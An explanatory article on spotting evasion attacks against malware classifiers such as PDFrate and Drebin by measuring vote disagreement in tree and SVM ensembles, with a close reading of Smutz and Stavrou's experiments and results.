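# Detecting evasion attacks by disagreement in tree and SVM ensembles, and setting the vote threshold

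## What are evasion attacks and voting ensembles?

Many malware detectors rely on a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to tell malicious files from benign ones. An evasion attack alters an input so that an already trained classifier mislabels it. In malware detection, the attacker alters a malicious file so that the classifier labels it benign. An ensemble is a classifier that combines the outputs of many separately trained classifiers, called its members, usually by counting their votes.

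Files altered to evade an ensemble often split its vote. Smutz and Stavrou use this in *When a Tree Falls* (2016), where the detector returns "uncertain" instead of "malicious" or "benign" if enough members disagree. Their aim was to detect, during classification, when the classifier was unreliable on a file. They did not claim to stop every evasion.

### From a file to a point in space

A classifier works on a feature vector, a list of numbers that other software produces by measuring a fixed set of the file's properties, called features, in a fixed order. PDFrate, the detector for malicious PDF documents that Smutz and Stavrou (2012) described in *Malicious PDF Detection using Metadata and Structural Features*, uses 202 features, including the number of font objects, the number of JavaScript markers, the length of the title and the ratio of pages to file size. None of these is harmful in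 itself, and many innocent forms contain JavaScript. PDFrate was designed on the assumption that malicious documents resemble one another in such properties whichever software flaw they exploit.

Features can also be yes-or-no facts. *Drebin* (Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues, 2014), a malware detector for Android apps, collects text strings from an app's code and from its manifest, a file that lists what the app needs. The strings fall into eight sets, including permissions, hardware components, calls to sensitive system functions, and network addresses. Each app is represented by a vector with one position for every distinct string in the collection of apps, about 545,000 in all. A position is 1 if the app contains that string and 0 if not. For example, an app that sends premium-rate text messages has a 1 for the permission to send SMS, a 1 for the telephony hardware, and 0 almost everywhere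 else.

Both detectors use static analysis, meaning they read a file without running it. This is quick, but as Arp and colleagues acknowledge, it can miss code that an app disguises or loads later.

With only two features, each file would be a point on a graph. The geometry is the same with 202 or 545,000 features, though nobody can draw it. Training fits a boundary to separate most malicious points from most benign ones, and the classifier gives a new file the label of the side it lands on. An evasion attack moves a malicious file's point to the benign side while the file still does its harm.

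### Trees and forests

A decision tree forms its boundary through a series of tests, each on one feature. A made-up tree for PDFs might check whether the file has any JavaScript, then whether it has fewer than three fonts, and label the file malicious if both are true. Each path through the tests ends in a leaf, and the label on that leaf is the tree's vote.

To grow a tree, the training algorithm finds the feature and cut-off that best separate all the examples into the two classes, splits the examples there, and repeats the step on each of the two groups. PDFrate's trees grow until every leaf holds examples of only one class. On the graph paper, each question is a straight cut parallel to an axis, so the tree divides the sheet into boxes. The tree's vote on a dot can change only if the dot moves out of its box, which may take only a tiny step.

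Trees grown that far fit their training examples very closely, accidents included. A random forest is the standard remedy. Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, defined it as a collection of trees, each grown with its own independent dose of randomness and each casting one vote for a class. In the forests he tested, the randomness enters in two places:

- Data bagging gives each tree its own random sample of the training examples. The sampling is with replacement, so some examples turn up more than once and about a third do not turn up at all.
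- At every question, the algorithm may choose only from a small random group of features. PDFrate has 1,000 trees and tries 43 of its 202 features at each question, about three times the usual default, because that setting worked best in tuning.

Feature bagging is a similar method that trains each member entirely on one random subset of the features, an idea that Breiman credits to work by Ho in 1998. The member never uses features outside that subset, whereas a tree that gets a new group of features at every question may use a large part of the full list.

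Why handicap the members like this? Breiman's answer is an upper bound on the forest's error rate:

error ≤ ρ(1 − s²) / s²

Here s is the strength of the trees, which with two classes equals twice the average share of correct votes, minus 1, and ρ is the average correlation between the trees' errors. Suppose the trees are right 90% of the time on average, so that s is 0.8. The bound is then about 11% if ρ is 0.2, and about 3% if ρ is 0.05. Breiman thought the bound was loose, so these figures don't predict the actual error, but they show why it helps to have members that make different mistakes.

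His experiments support this. On a set of letter images, the individual trees got 19.8% of cases wrong and the forest got 3.5% wrong. On sonar readings, the trees got 31.7% wrong and the forest 15.9%. The comparison somewhat overstates the forest's advantage, because the individual trees were taken from the forest and had been grown under restrictions that weakened them. A tree grown alone on all the data would probably have done better.

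### Support vector machines

A support vector machine, or SVM, draws one boundary instead of many small cuts. In its linear form the boundary is flat (a line on graph paper, a hyperplane in more dimensions), and training places it so as to leave the widest possible gap between the two classes. The result is one weight per feature. For yes-or-no features like Drebin's, scoring an app x is then just addition:

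f(x) = the sum of the weights w of all features present in x

An app counts as malicious if f(x) exceeds a threshold t. For example, with invented weights of +0.9 for the permission to send SMS, +0.3 for telephony hardware and −0.5 for a component common in harmless apps, an app with all three features scores 0.7, which is malicious if t is 0.5. The difference f(x) − t is proportional to the dot's signed distance from the boundary, so it shows which side the dot is on and how far away it lies. Drebin can also use the weights to explain a detection by listing the features that contributed most to it.

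To draw a curved boundary, an SVM uses a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. The SVM scores a file by comparing it with selected training examples, called support vectors, and adding up the weighted similarities. *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure* (Šrndić and Laskov, 2013) presents a PDF detector built on such an SVM. Later papers call this detector Hidost.

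On the 10,000 documents that trained PDFrate, Smutz and Stavrou measured an error rate of 17% for an SVM and 0.19% for a random forest, both with default settings. The SVM's high error rate reflects the default settings more than a weakness of SVMs in general. Hidost's tuned SVM, which used different features, missed only 44 of 38,207 malicious PDFs.

Drebin and Hidost are each a single SVM, not an ensemble, so each produces one score and no votes. Training many SVMs on different random samples creates an ensemble whose members can vote as trees do.

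### Counting votes and counting errors

The vote score, v, is the share of ensemble members that vote "malicious". The ensemble classifies an input as malicious when v exceeds the vote threshold, which is usually 0.5.

For example, a forest of ten trees might vote on four files, with v as the fraction of trees that vote malicious. An ordinary report gets one malicious vote, so v is 0.1. A well-known piece of malware gets nine, so v is 0.9. A malicious file that its author has altered gets four, and so does a harmless tax form full of scripts. At a threshold of 0.5, the ensemble labels the altered malware benign, which is a false negative. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 catches it but also flags the tax form, which is a false positive. No threshold can separate these two files, because they have the same score. Mutual agreement, A = 2|v − 0.5|, measures how far the vote is from an even split,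 which a threshold doesn't take into account.

Error rates put the same trade-off in terms of whole collections. The false positive rate is the share of benign files that the detector flags, and the detection rate is the share of malicious files that it catches. When Smutz and Stavrou ran PDFrate on 100,000 documents, nearly all from a university network, a threshold of 0.5 caught all 297 malicious ones and flagged 243 of the 99,703 benign ones. A false positive rate of 0.24% sounds tiny, yet about 45% of the alarms were false, simply because benign files are so much more common. At a threshold of 0.8 the false alarms fell to 21, and 20 malicious documents got through. (The "true" labels came mostly from five virus scanners with some manual checking, so malware that all five missed would have counted as benign.)

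### What an attacker changes, and what an attacker knows

Evasion leaves the training alone. The attacker takes the classifier as it is and changes the input. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, write the problem as a search for the nearest input with a different label:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to c(x) ≠ c(x′)

Here x is the original feature vector, x′ the altered one, c the classifier, and d a distance that represents the attacker's effort, such as the number of features changed.

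This describes feature vectors, but an attacker needs a file. In *Automatically Evading Classifiers* (Xu, Qi and Evans, 2016), an evasive variant must keep its malicious behaviour as well as be labelled benign. Features also depend on one another. In PDFrate, a longer author name changes the file size, which in turn changes features that record the positions of certain items in the file. A vector that would evade the classifier may therefore not correspond to any working file.

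A mimicry attack makes a malicious input resemble benign ones in the features that the classifier measures. An attacker can add benign-looking traits to a malicious file or hide malicious content in a benign one. Researchers have tried both methods on PDFrate, in attacks named Mimicus and Reverse Mimicry, respectively.

How well an evasion attack works depends a good deal on what the attacker knows. In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, Šrndić and Laskov label this knowledge with three letters: F for the feature set, T for the training data and C for the classification algorithm and its settings. An FT attacker, for example, knows the features and the training data but little about the algorithm. Of the eight possible combinations, they tested the four that include F, because they knew of no technique for an attacker who doesn't know the features.

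An attacker who doesn't have a copy of the real classifier can imitate it by training a surrogate on malicious and benign files they collect. The attacker looks offline for inputs that fool the surrogate, then submits them to the real target. This has a fair chance of working because different learning methods tend to pick up the same broad statistical patterns. It works less well if the attacker's files poorly represent the target's training data.

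An attacker with white-box access knows the full model. Kantchelian and colleagues assume this access because they want to know how fragile tree ensembles are in the worst case. An attacker with black-box access can only see the model's answers or imitate the model. Some black-box systems reveal more than others. PDFrate's public website returned the vote score, so visitors could watch the score fall as they changed a file. In *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (2017), the attacker gets only the final decision, malicious or benign.

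An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence in order to defeat it. The term is sometimes used more loosely. In UVA Security Research Group's *Evading Machine Learning Classifiers* (2015), an "adaptive adversary" automatically explores variants of a file, without facing any special defence. PDFrate's history shows why a defence needs more than one kind of test. Its designers had proposed adding simulated mimicry examples to the training data. Šrndić and Laskov rebuilt that defence and confirmed that it worked against the attack it was designed for, but detection accuracy fell below 10% against attacks that did not match that one.

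### PDFrate, Drebin and Hidost

PDFrate extracts features by searching a document's raw bytes for text patterns, without properly parsing the PDF format. This makes it fast and able to handle broken files, but it can't read anything inside compressed parts of the document. One of its public versions was trained on the Contagio collection of 5,000 benign and 5,000 malicious PDFs, and the list of those files is public. PDFrate is well suited to studying disagreement among trees because it is a random forest that reports its vote score.

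Hidost parses the PDF, which is a hierarchy of objects inside other objects. A structural path is the chain of names that leads from the top of the hierarchy to one item. For example, "/Pages/Count" leads to the number of pages, and "/OpenAction/JS" leads to a script that runs when the document opens. Šrndić and Laskov found over nine million distinct paths in their collection and kept the 6,087 that occurred in at least 1,000 files. Each feature records only whether one of these paths is present. In laboratory tests, the SVM raised 10 false alarms on about 90,000 benign files. Its detection rate was 95% on malicious files collected about two months after its training data, down from 99.9%.

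Drebin learns its weights on an ordinary computer and then runs on the phone, where checking an app took about ten seconds on average. In tests with 123,453 benign apps and 5,560 malicious ones, it detected 94% of the malware at a false positive rate of 1%.

These detectors date from 2012 (PDFrate), 2013 (Hidost) and 2014 (Drebin). PDFrate had some use in real intrusion detection, according to Smutz and Stavrou, but all three now matter as test beds rather than as examples of current products. Researchers return to them because the methods are well documented and much of the data is available, so they can compare new attacks and defences with older results. The detectors' accuracy figures were measured on the malware of their time. In *A Deep Dive inside DREBIN*, Daoudi, Allix and colleagues (2021) investigated whether Drebin's high scores depended on the age of the dataset.

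## Why would an attacked input split the vote?

A classifier's training examples are a reliable guide only to inputs that resemble them. If a new PDF resembles hundreds of malicious PDFs in the training set, almost any tree will classify it as malicious, whichever features the tree uses. When a PDF resembles nothing in the training set, each tree has to extrapolate, applying its cuts in a region where there were no examples to test them. Smutz and Stavrou argue that randomness in training makes the trees extrapolate differently, so they disagree more the farther a file lies from the training data.

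Attacked files tend to land in that region because their disguise is incomplete. In *Discerning Machine Learning Degradation via Ensemble Classifier Mutual Agreement Analysis*, an early version of the same study, Smutz and Stavrou (2015) found that the Mimicus attack could influence 68 of PDFrate's 202 features. The attacker can't set even those 68 all to the desired values, because the features are linked, so the finished file ends up between the original malware and a benign document.

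Suppose malicious PDFs in the training set have scripts and hardly any fonts, while benign ones have fonts and no scripts. An attacked file has scripts and plenty of fonts. Trees that decide by scripts vote malicious, and trees that decide by fonts vote benign. Both features always led to the same answer on the training data, so that data doesn't favor either one. If 430 of 1,000 trees decide by scripts, the vote score is 0.43.

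*Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) shows this happening in an experiment from outside security. Forests were trained on 200 points with two features that nearly always rose and fell together, only one of which affected the quantity being predicted. Almost no training points had one feature high and the other low. For such a point, each tree based its prediction on examples from one end of the data or the other, depending on which feature it had split on. These forests predicted a number instead of a class, and the experiment involved no attack, but the same thing can happen with a file that has both scripts and fonts.

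### Do the same trees fail every time?

If the disagreement came from a few bad trees, it would reveal little about the file, and removing those trees would improve the forest. Smutz and Stavrou tested the first 25 of the 1,000 trees in the Contagio-trained version of PDFrate against nine attacks, six of them variants of Mimicus and three of Reverse Mimicry. For each attack, they marked whether each tree voted correctly more often than the forest's average, less often, or about as often (within half a standard deviation).

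Across the nine attacks, 22 of the 25 trees received all three marks, and every tree fell below average at least once. Smutz and Stavrou concluded that no tree was strong or weak against every attack. In the 2015 version, they also looked for a property that made individual trees resistant to evasion and found none.

They attribute the variation to random noise in extrapolation, which slightly overstates the role of noise. The second and third trees did better than average against all six Mimicus variants but against none of the Reverse Mimicry attacks. The twenty-fourth tree did worse than average against all six Mimicus variants but better than average against two of the three Reverse Mimicry attacks. With only 25 trees and such coarse scores, the evidence is weak, but a tree's weaknesses seem to depend on the kind of attack. That would make sense if they come from the features the tree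 happened to use.

### Mutual agreement and the four outcomes

To turn disagreement into a check, Smutz and Stavrou calculate the mutual agreement from the vote score v:

A = 2|v − 0.5|

A is the share of votes left over after opposing votes cancel out. If 80% of the members vote malicious and 20% vote benign, the benign votes cancel an equal number of malicious votes and 60% remain, so A is 0.6. If 49% vote malicious, A is 0.02. An ordinary majority vote labels that file benign, the same label it would give if every member voted benign.

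Smutz and Stavrou accept the majority's verdict only when A reaches an agreement threshold. They mostly set it at 50%, which divides the range of vote scores into four equal parts:

| Vote score | Outcome | If the file is in fact malicious |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | Benign | Strong evasion |
| Above 0.25, below 0.5 | Uncertain (benign) | Weak evasion |
| 0.5 to just below 0.75 | Uncertain (malicious) | Weak evasion |
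| 0.75 to 1 | Malicious | No evasion |

The words in brackets show which way an ordinary vote would have gone. Three files illustrate the arithmetic:

- At v = 0.97, A is 2 × 0.47 = 0.94, and the outcome is malicious.
- At v = 0.43, A is 2 × 0.07 = 0.14, and the outcome is uncertain (benign). The script-and-font file from the example above would have passed an ordinary vote, but here it raises a flag.
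- At v = 0.10, A is 2 × 0.40 = 0.80, and the outcome is benign.

The last file could be a harmless report or well-disguised malware, and the formula gives the same result in either case.

A weak evasion is a malicious file whose score falls below the malicious range but stays above the benign range. This includes files that score between 0.5 and 0.75, which an ordinary threshold would have caught anyway. A strong evasion is a malicious file whose score is typical of benign files.

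A adds no information to v. It is below 0.5 exactly when v lies between 0.25 and 0.75. The straight-line formula isn't essential, since any curve with its low point at an even split and its high points at the two ends could give the same band. The option to withhold a verdict is new. In their conference talk, Smutz and Stavrou called A a proxy for confidence. It is not the probability that the verdict is correct, and its quality as a proxy depends on the features and the training data.

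### An earlier use of agreement

Chinavle, Kolari and colleagues (2009), in *Ensembles in Adversarial Classification for Spam*, had already measured mutual agreement among classifiers for a different purpose. They wanted to detect when changes in spammers' tactics had made a spam blog filter out of date, without paying people to label new examples. Each of their filters used its own kind of feature, such as words, HTML tags or outgoing links. The mutual agreement of two filters was the share of blogs in a batch that both labeled the same way, which can be calculated without knowing the correct labels.

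A text-based filter and a tag-based filter agreed on 76% of the 2005 blogs they were trained on and 69.5% of a set of blogs from 2006. The two sets came from different sources, so time may not explain the whole drop. Chinavle and colleagues then retrained filters whenever a pair's agreement fell below 95% of its starting level, using the ensemble's majority vote in place of human labels.

Without retraining, the five-filter ensemble was 93% accurate on the 2006 blogs. Retraining every filter after each batch of 100 blogs raised accuracy to 95.1% and took 65 retrainings. Retraining only the filter that appeared in the most weakened pairs raised accuracy to 94.9% and took about seven retrainings.

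Chinavle and colleagues compare two classifiers over many inputs to decide whether a classifier needs retraining, and they treat the majority vote as correct. Smutz and Stavrou compare all the members on a single input to decide whether the majority can be trusted on that input. If it can't, someone has to determine the correct label another way. This difference matters under attack because, if a new trick fools most of the filters, retraining on the majority's labels trains the rest to make the same mistake.

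### Why the score of a single SVM gives no warning

A single SVM also produces a graded score. This score measures distance from the decision boundary, which has little to do with distance from the training data, so it isn't a reliable measure of uncertainty.

The invented SMS app from earlier scored 0.7 against a threshold of 0.5. Adding three more components common in harmless apps, at −0.5 each, would lower its score to −0.8. That is far enough below the threshold to look like a confident benign classification, even if no app in the training set ever combined those components with the permission to send SMS. Each further step an attacker takes past the boundary makes the benign classification look more certain.

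Smutz and Stavrou repeated a Mimicus attack aimed at an SVM imitation of PDFrate. The SVM gave the attacked files an average 8.9% probability of being malicious, or 91.1% confidence in the wrong answer. Several SVMs that used different features could still have disagreed about such files, because an SVM that doesn't use the disguised features relies only on the others.

### Does distance really split the vote?

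The weakest part of the argument is the claim that disagreement grows with distance. A tree's vote stops changing once a file is past the tree's outermost cut. If no tree has a cut above 200 fonts, a file with 300 fonts and an otherwise identical file with 30,000 get the same votes, although the second is much stranger.

*Predicting into unknown space?* (Meyer and Pebesma, 2020) demonstrates this problem in random forests of the kind used for environmental maps. Outside the range of the training data, the trees' predictions became highly unreliable, but their spread stayed constant. Instead of using the votes, Meyer and Pebesma measured the distance from a new point to its nearest training example.

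More recent work on uncertainty raises the same doubt. *Multivariate Uncertainty Quantification with Tomographic Quantile Forests* (2025) describes tree methods as poorly suited to measuring a lack of knowledge, because the way trees are built makes them extrapolate badly. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) compared ways of spotting unfamiliar data. The uncertainty due to disagreement between members was clearly the best signal on every dataset for ensembles of neural networks, but it wasn't always the best for ensembles of boosted trees, where each tree corrects the errors of earlier ones.

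None of these works tested PDFrate or dealt with attackers, and boosted trees differ from random forests. The works also don't contradict the script-and-font example. But they suggest a narrower explanation than Smutz and Stavrou's: votes split when some of an input's features indicate one class and others indicate another, and a very strange input may contain no such conflict.

One of Smutz and Stavrou's own results fits this reading. They rebuilt Drebin as a random forest and withheld one family of Android malware at a time from its training. Most of the withheld families split the vote, but the forest classified a family labelled Q as benign with high agreement. Drebin's features were good enough to detect family Q once the training set included it. Without those examples, the family was too unlike other malware to be flagged. A likely reason is that nearly every tree classifies an app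 with few traits of known malware as benign, however new the app is.

Votes can also split without an attack. In their 2015 version, Smutz and Stavrou attribute low agreement to features that carry too little information or to inadequate training data. Either problem can affect a benign file, so an uncertain outcome is a reason to examine a file more closely but is not in itself evidence of an attack.

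### When the members agree and are wrong

High agreement among the members doesn't show that they are right. Chinavle and colleagues had already conceded that two classifiers can agree and both be wrong, but they expected the danger to shrink as the number of classifiers grew, provided that the classifiers stayed diverse. That is reasonable for accidental mistakes but less reassuring against an attacker, because one well-chosen change affects every member that relies on the altered feature.

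Ensemble members aren't automatically diverse, either. *Towards Improving the Trustworthiness of Hardware based Malware Detector* (2021) reports poor uncertainty scores from an ensemble of SVMs trained on different random samples of the data. It attributes this to SVM training being a convex problem, in which every search leads to the same best solution. Similar samples then produce nearly the same boundary, so the members rarely disagree. Smutz and Stavrou likewise found that SVMs needed different features, not just different examples, for their disagreement to be useful.

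Even diverse members can't distinguish a malicious file from a benign one if the two match in every feature. The files then also match in every subset of the features, so each member gives both the same vote. The same holds if the harmful part lies where the software that measures the features can't read it.

One of the Reverse Mimicry attacks placed a malicious PDF inside a compressed part of a benign PDF. The Contagio version of PDFrate gave the malicious PDF a vote score of 0.976 on its own, but the files that concealed it averaged about 0.03. Those scores correspond to mutual agreement of roughly 0.95 and 0.94, so the trees agreed about as strongly on the wrong verdict as on the right one.

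Smutz and Stavrou acknowledge this limit. They claim that the ensemble will classify new attacks as malicious or uncertain if attackers can't tamper with how features are measured and if the features are real signs of harm. These conditions are hard to meet for a detector like PDFrate, which Mimicus fooled with decoy items that a PDF reader ignores. Even when the conditions hold only in part, the check still makes evasion harder. Under an ordinary vote, a malicious file passes once half the trees classify it as benign. With a 50% agreement threshold, it passes only if three quarters of them do.

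## What did the disagreement check catch in PDF and Android malware?

The check's performance on ordinary files matters as much as its performance on malicious ones, because marking every file "uncertain" would catch every attack. Smutz and Stavrou tested it on both kinds of files, mostly with an agreement threshold of 50%, which marks a file "uncertain" if its vote score is between 0.25 and 0.75.

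### Ordinary network traffic

The ordinary files were 110,000 PDFs that a monitor had collected from a working network's web and email traffic. Smutz and Stavrou randomly set aside 10,000 for a retraining experiment and ran PDFrate on the other 100,000. Months after the collection, antivirus engines identified 273 of those 100,000 as malicious.

PDFrate's website offered several models that differed only in their training data. The Contagio model was trained on the public Contagio collection of 10,000 documents. The University model was trained on more than 100,000 documents, and its makers never published the list of them.

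| Model | True label | Benign | Uncertain (benign) | Uncertain (malicious) | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contagio | 99,727 benign | 98,076 | 1,408 | 203 | 40 |
| Contagio | 273 malicious | 0 | 0 | 19 | 254 |
| University | 99,727 benign | 99,217 | 360 | 95 | 55 |
| University | 273 malicious | 0 | 0 | 0 | 273 |

The trees nearly always agree on everyday PDFs. The band covers half the range of possible scores, but only 1.63% of the documents fell within it under the Contagio model and 0.46% under the University model.

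The check caught no additional malware here because the ordinary vote had missed none. At a threshold of 0.5, the Contagio model raised 243 false alarms. With the band, only 40 of those remained firm verdicts of "malicious", and the other 203 became uncertain. Another 19 malicious documents also became uncertain, as did 1,408 harmless ones that an ordinary vote would have passed. An operator who investigated everything not clearly benign would open 1,924 documents to find the 273 malicious ones, or about seven for each. Under the University model, the operator would open 783, or fewer than three for each.

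The University model's perfect score on malware may be inflated because the model may have been trained on the same documents. Šrndić and Laskov presumed that its training data was the university collection from PDFrate's 2012 evaluation. That collection contained 297 malicious documents, which is also the total here when the 24 in the set-aside portion are added to the 273. The overlap probably isn't complete, since the model firmly rated 55 benign documents as malicious, which would be strange if it had been trained on them as benign. Still, the Contagio figures are the safer guide to how PDFrate would behave on an unfamiliar network.

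In an earlier test, reported in the 2015 version of the study, Smutz and Stavrou drew 12,000 PDFs from VirusTotal, a service that scans submitted files with many antivirus engines. The sample had 500 benign and 500 malicious files from each month from November 2013 through October 2014. The Contagio model's ordinary vote missed 2,087 of the 6,000 malicious files. The disagreement check marked 1,246 of these as uncertain and left 841 with a confident benign verdict. For the University model, the check reduced the misses from 215 to 95.

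The check marked a larger share of files as uncertain than it did on the network, partly because half of these files were malicious and malicious files split the vote more often. The uncertain rate was 18.9% for the Contagio model and 3.68% for the University model. Smutz and Stavrou suggested that this rate could serve as an estimate of a model's error rate when the correct labels are unknown. For the Contagio model, the uncertain rate was close to the true error rate of 18.1%, partly by chance, because the 851 errors outside the uncertain band nearly balanced the 947 correct votes inside it. For the University model, the uncertain rate was almost twice the true error rate of 1.9%.

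The uncertain files weren't especially novel. The flaw they exploited most often had been known since 2010 and was also the most common in the whole collection. Accuracy also held up over the year, and Smutz and Stavrou suspected that few people submitting files were trying to evade PDFrate. They needed purpose-built attacks to learn how the check handles deliberate evasion.

### Malware disguised as ordinary documents

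The Mimicus attack started from 100 malicious PDFs in the Contagio model's training set. Before the attack disguised them, the model gave 97 of them a vote score of 1.

Šrndić and Laskov varied what the attacker knew. An attacker without the training data used a substitute collection of the same size, with malicious files from VirusTotal and benign ones from web searches. An attacker who didn't know the algorithm imitated PDFrate with an SVM instead of a random forest. The attack made each malicious file resemble 30 benign documents in turn, scored the results on the attacker's own imitation of PDFrate, and submitted only the best one to the real PDFrate. Even the best-informed attacker could reproduce only 135 of the 202 features.

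Smutz and Stavrou repeated these attacks against the Contagio model, with 100 files in each scenario:

| What the attacker knew | Ordinary vote says benign | Benign even with the band | Uncertain | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features (F) | 72 | 2 | 96 | 2 |
| Features and algorithm (FC) | 85 | 7 | 93 | 0 |
| Features and training data (FT) | 74 | 10 | 90 | 0 |
| All three (FTC) | 95 | 33 | 67 | 0 |

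Each scenario used 100 files. An attacker with all three kinds of knowledge would have got 95 past an ordinary vote, but got 33 past the check. Attackers with less knowledge got 10 or fewer past it. Two more Mimicus variants, which used a gradient attack against an SVM imitation, got 7 and 4 files through. With samples this small, the difference between 7 and 10 could easily be chance, but the difference between 10 and 33 is unlikely to be.

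The training data matters so much partly because an attacker without it can't tell which disguises work. In the FC scenario, where the attacker lacked this data, the median file scored about 18% on the attacker's imitation of PDFrate, well inside the benign region. On the real PDFrate it scored 37%, well inside the uncertain band. When the attacker had all three kinds of knowledge, the median score was 29% on the imitation and 28% on PDFrate.

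When Smutz and Stavrou gave the University model the files from the FTC scenario, it classified only 7 of the 100 as benign, down from 33, because the attacker had copied a training set that this model didn't use. In the 2015 version, they pointed out that the training data is the part of a detector that operators can most easily customise and keep secret. Features and algorithms are harder to hide in a widely distributed product.

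However, the median score of 28% was only three points above the lower edge of the band, so a modest improvement in the attack would have pushed most of the files below it. Mimicus predates the check, so it wasn't designed to reach 25%. The files didn't land in the band just because the attack stopped at 50%, since it looked for the lowest score among its 30 candidates. But an attacker who knew about the band could have kept trying new disguises for every file that scored 28%. *Shrinking and Exploring Adversarial Search Spaces* (Evans, 2017) reported a later search aimed at a threshold of 0.25.

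Smutz and Stavrou concluded that these attacks were weaker than researchers had supposed. That is true of the attacks in their existing form, but it is little evidence of how hard the check is to beat on purpose.

### Malicious content inside benign documents

Reverse mimicry hides malicious content in a benign PDF while changing the document's structure as little as possible. Maiorca, Corona and Giacinto (2013) introduced it in *Looking at the bag is not enough to find the bomb* to defeat detectors that rely on structure. An attacker needs much less knowledge of PDFrate for reverse mimicry than for Mimicus.

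Of the three variants, EXEembed hid a malicious program in the benign document, PDFembed hid a complete malicious PDF, and JSinject inserted a malicious script. Maiorca and colleagues supplied about 500 files of each variant from their later work, and Smutz and Stavrou tested a random 100 of each. The table shows how many files each model labelled benign.

| Attack | Contagio, ordinary vote | Contagio, with the band | University, ordinary vote | University, with the band |
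|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXEembed | 99 | 77 | 4 | 0 |
| PDFembed | 100 | 93 | 100 | 81 |
| JSinject | 97 | 30 | 22 | 0 |
| All 300 files | 296 | 200 | 126 | 81 |

With the check in place, the Contagio model still classified 67% of the files as benign. Most of the files the check caught were JSinject attacks. The two embedding attacks left so much of the benign document intact, and so little visible trace of the malicious part, that most trees voted benign.

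The University model did far better, mainly because of its training data. Switching to it reduced the misses from 296 to 126 without the band, and adding the band removed another 45. Smutz and Stavrou treat this as evidence that the check depends on good training data, which seems right.

According to the 2015 version, however, the University model's makers had retrained it after Maiorca and colleagues submitted their attack files to PDFrate's website, and Smutz and Stavrou used the retrained model. If the new training set included any of those files, the model had already been trained on examples of the attack. The 2016 results for the University model are identical to those in the 2015 version, so the same doubt applies to them.

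The Contagio results also contain a discrepancy that Smutz and Stavrou couldn't explain. JSinject files had an average vote score of 14.8% in the original attack study, deep in the benign region, but 31.4% when Smutz and Stavrou measured what they believed were the same submissions. Only the higher average is inside the band, so the check might have caught many fewer of these files on the original scores.

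PDFembed was the only attack to get past both the University model and the check, with 81 of 100 files. PDFrate couldn't read the compressed part of the host document where the malicious PDF sat. Once Smutz and Stavrou extracted the hidden PDF, the University model gave it a vote score of 1. They add that operators usually run PDFrate inside a larger system that unpacks compressed content and passes each embedded file to the right detector. This attack would fail in such a system.

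All 100 PDFembed files contained the same malicious document, and the JSinject files reused its script. The tests therefore covered a wide range of host documents but very little variety in hidden malware, so they are weak evidence of how often new malware would split the vote.

### Android malware families missing from the training data

In the Android experiment, Smutz and Stavrou tested whether the check would flag malware that was unfamiliar but not disguised. They used the Drebin collection because it sorts malware into families, which are groups of apps that share an origin or much of their code.

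To get an ensemble, they trained a forest of 1,000 trees on 891 features instead of Drebin's half a million. They kept all permissions and system calls, kept only the app components and similar names that occurred more than 100 times, and ignored individual web addresses, which change too often. With an ordinary vote, the forest detected 92.3% of malware at a false positive rate of 1.06%, slightly worse than Drebin's 94% at 1%.

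They then took the 20 largest families, lettered A to T, and withheld one at a time from training. On average, the forest marked 75.2% of the withheld family uncertain and 8.2% malicious, for a total of 83.4% flagged. Drebin's SVM detected 50.6%. In family A, for example, most apps had vote scores near the middle of the range, which suggests that they did not closely resemble either the benign or the malicious apps in the training data.

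Three families behaved differently:

- Family P resembled other malware so closely that the forest recognised it without any examples.
- Family Q passed as benign for want of training examples.
- Family R also passed as benign, but training examples wouldn't have helped much. Its apps mostly serve to download other malware and do little that looks malicious themselves, so Drebin's features can't reliably pick them out.

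Leaving out these three, the forest flagged an average of 89.7% of a family and the SVM detected 53.2%.

But this comparison favors the forest. Drebin's SVM was allowed to flag 1% of benign apps. With no family withheld, the forest put about 4.5% of benign apps in the uncertain band and labelled another 0.35% malicious, flagging nearly 5% in all. An SVM allowed to flag 5% would presumably have caught more unfamiliar malware too, but it is hard to guess how much of the 33-point gap would remain. A fairer test would have set both detectors to flag the same share of benign apps and then compared them on the withheld families.

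The 8.2% matters as much as the 75.2%, because the forest firmly labeled very few apps from a new family as malicious, far fewer than the SVM did. Nearly all of the forest's advantage depends on someone following up on the uncertain apps. If an app store let those apps through, the SVM would protect its users better.

This test also used unfamiliar malware rather than evasion attacks. The apps dated from 2010 to 2012, before Drebin existed, so their developers couldn't have been trying to fool it. Most families were unfamiliar in ways that gave the trees conflicting evidence, but an attacker could choose changes that all point towards "benign".

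### Retraining on the flagged files

Flagged files can also be used for retraining. If the members disagree because the training data lacks similar examples, labelling those files and adding them to the training data should help more than adding files the model already handles well. The original Drebin tests suggest that even a few examples of a new family can help a lot, since adding ten to the SVM's training data raised its average detection performance by more than 25%.

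Smutz and Stavrou tried the idea on the 10,000 network documents they had set aside. The Contagio model scored 200 of them above the benign region. They added these 200, correctly labelled, to the original 10,000 training documents and trained a new forest. For comparison, they trained other forests with larger random samples from the set-aside documents, and one with all of them. They then ran every forest on the same 100,000 documents as before.

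| Added to the Contagio data | Uncertain documents | False alarms, ordinary vote | False alarms outside the band | Malicious documents scoring below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,630 | 243 | 40 | 0 |
| 2,500 at random | 381 | 130 | 32 | 14 |
| 5,000 at random | 289 | 83 | 12 | 14 |
| 7,500 at random | 236 | 56 | 7 | 14 |
| 200 flagged | 230 | 38 | 12 | 14 |
| All 10,000 | 200 | 53 | 5 | 14 |

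Training on the 200 flagged documents reduced the number of uncertain documents slightly more than training on 7,500 random ones, and nearly as much as training on all 10,000. It also gave the fewest false alarms of any option under the ordinary vote. Using only 200 documents saves a lot of labour, because someone has to establish the correct label of every training document. An operator who investigated everything not clearly benign would now open 494 documents instead of 1,924 to find the same 273 malicious ones.

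Smutz and Stavrou report that an ordinary vote would have misclassified 57 of the 200 flagged documents, with 43 false alarms and 14 missed malicious documents. The figure of 14 looks wrong. The set-aside portion contained only 24 malicious documents, and the same model missed none of the 273 in the other portion, a difference that a random split is very unlikely to have produced. The results in the table don't depend on this figure.

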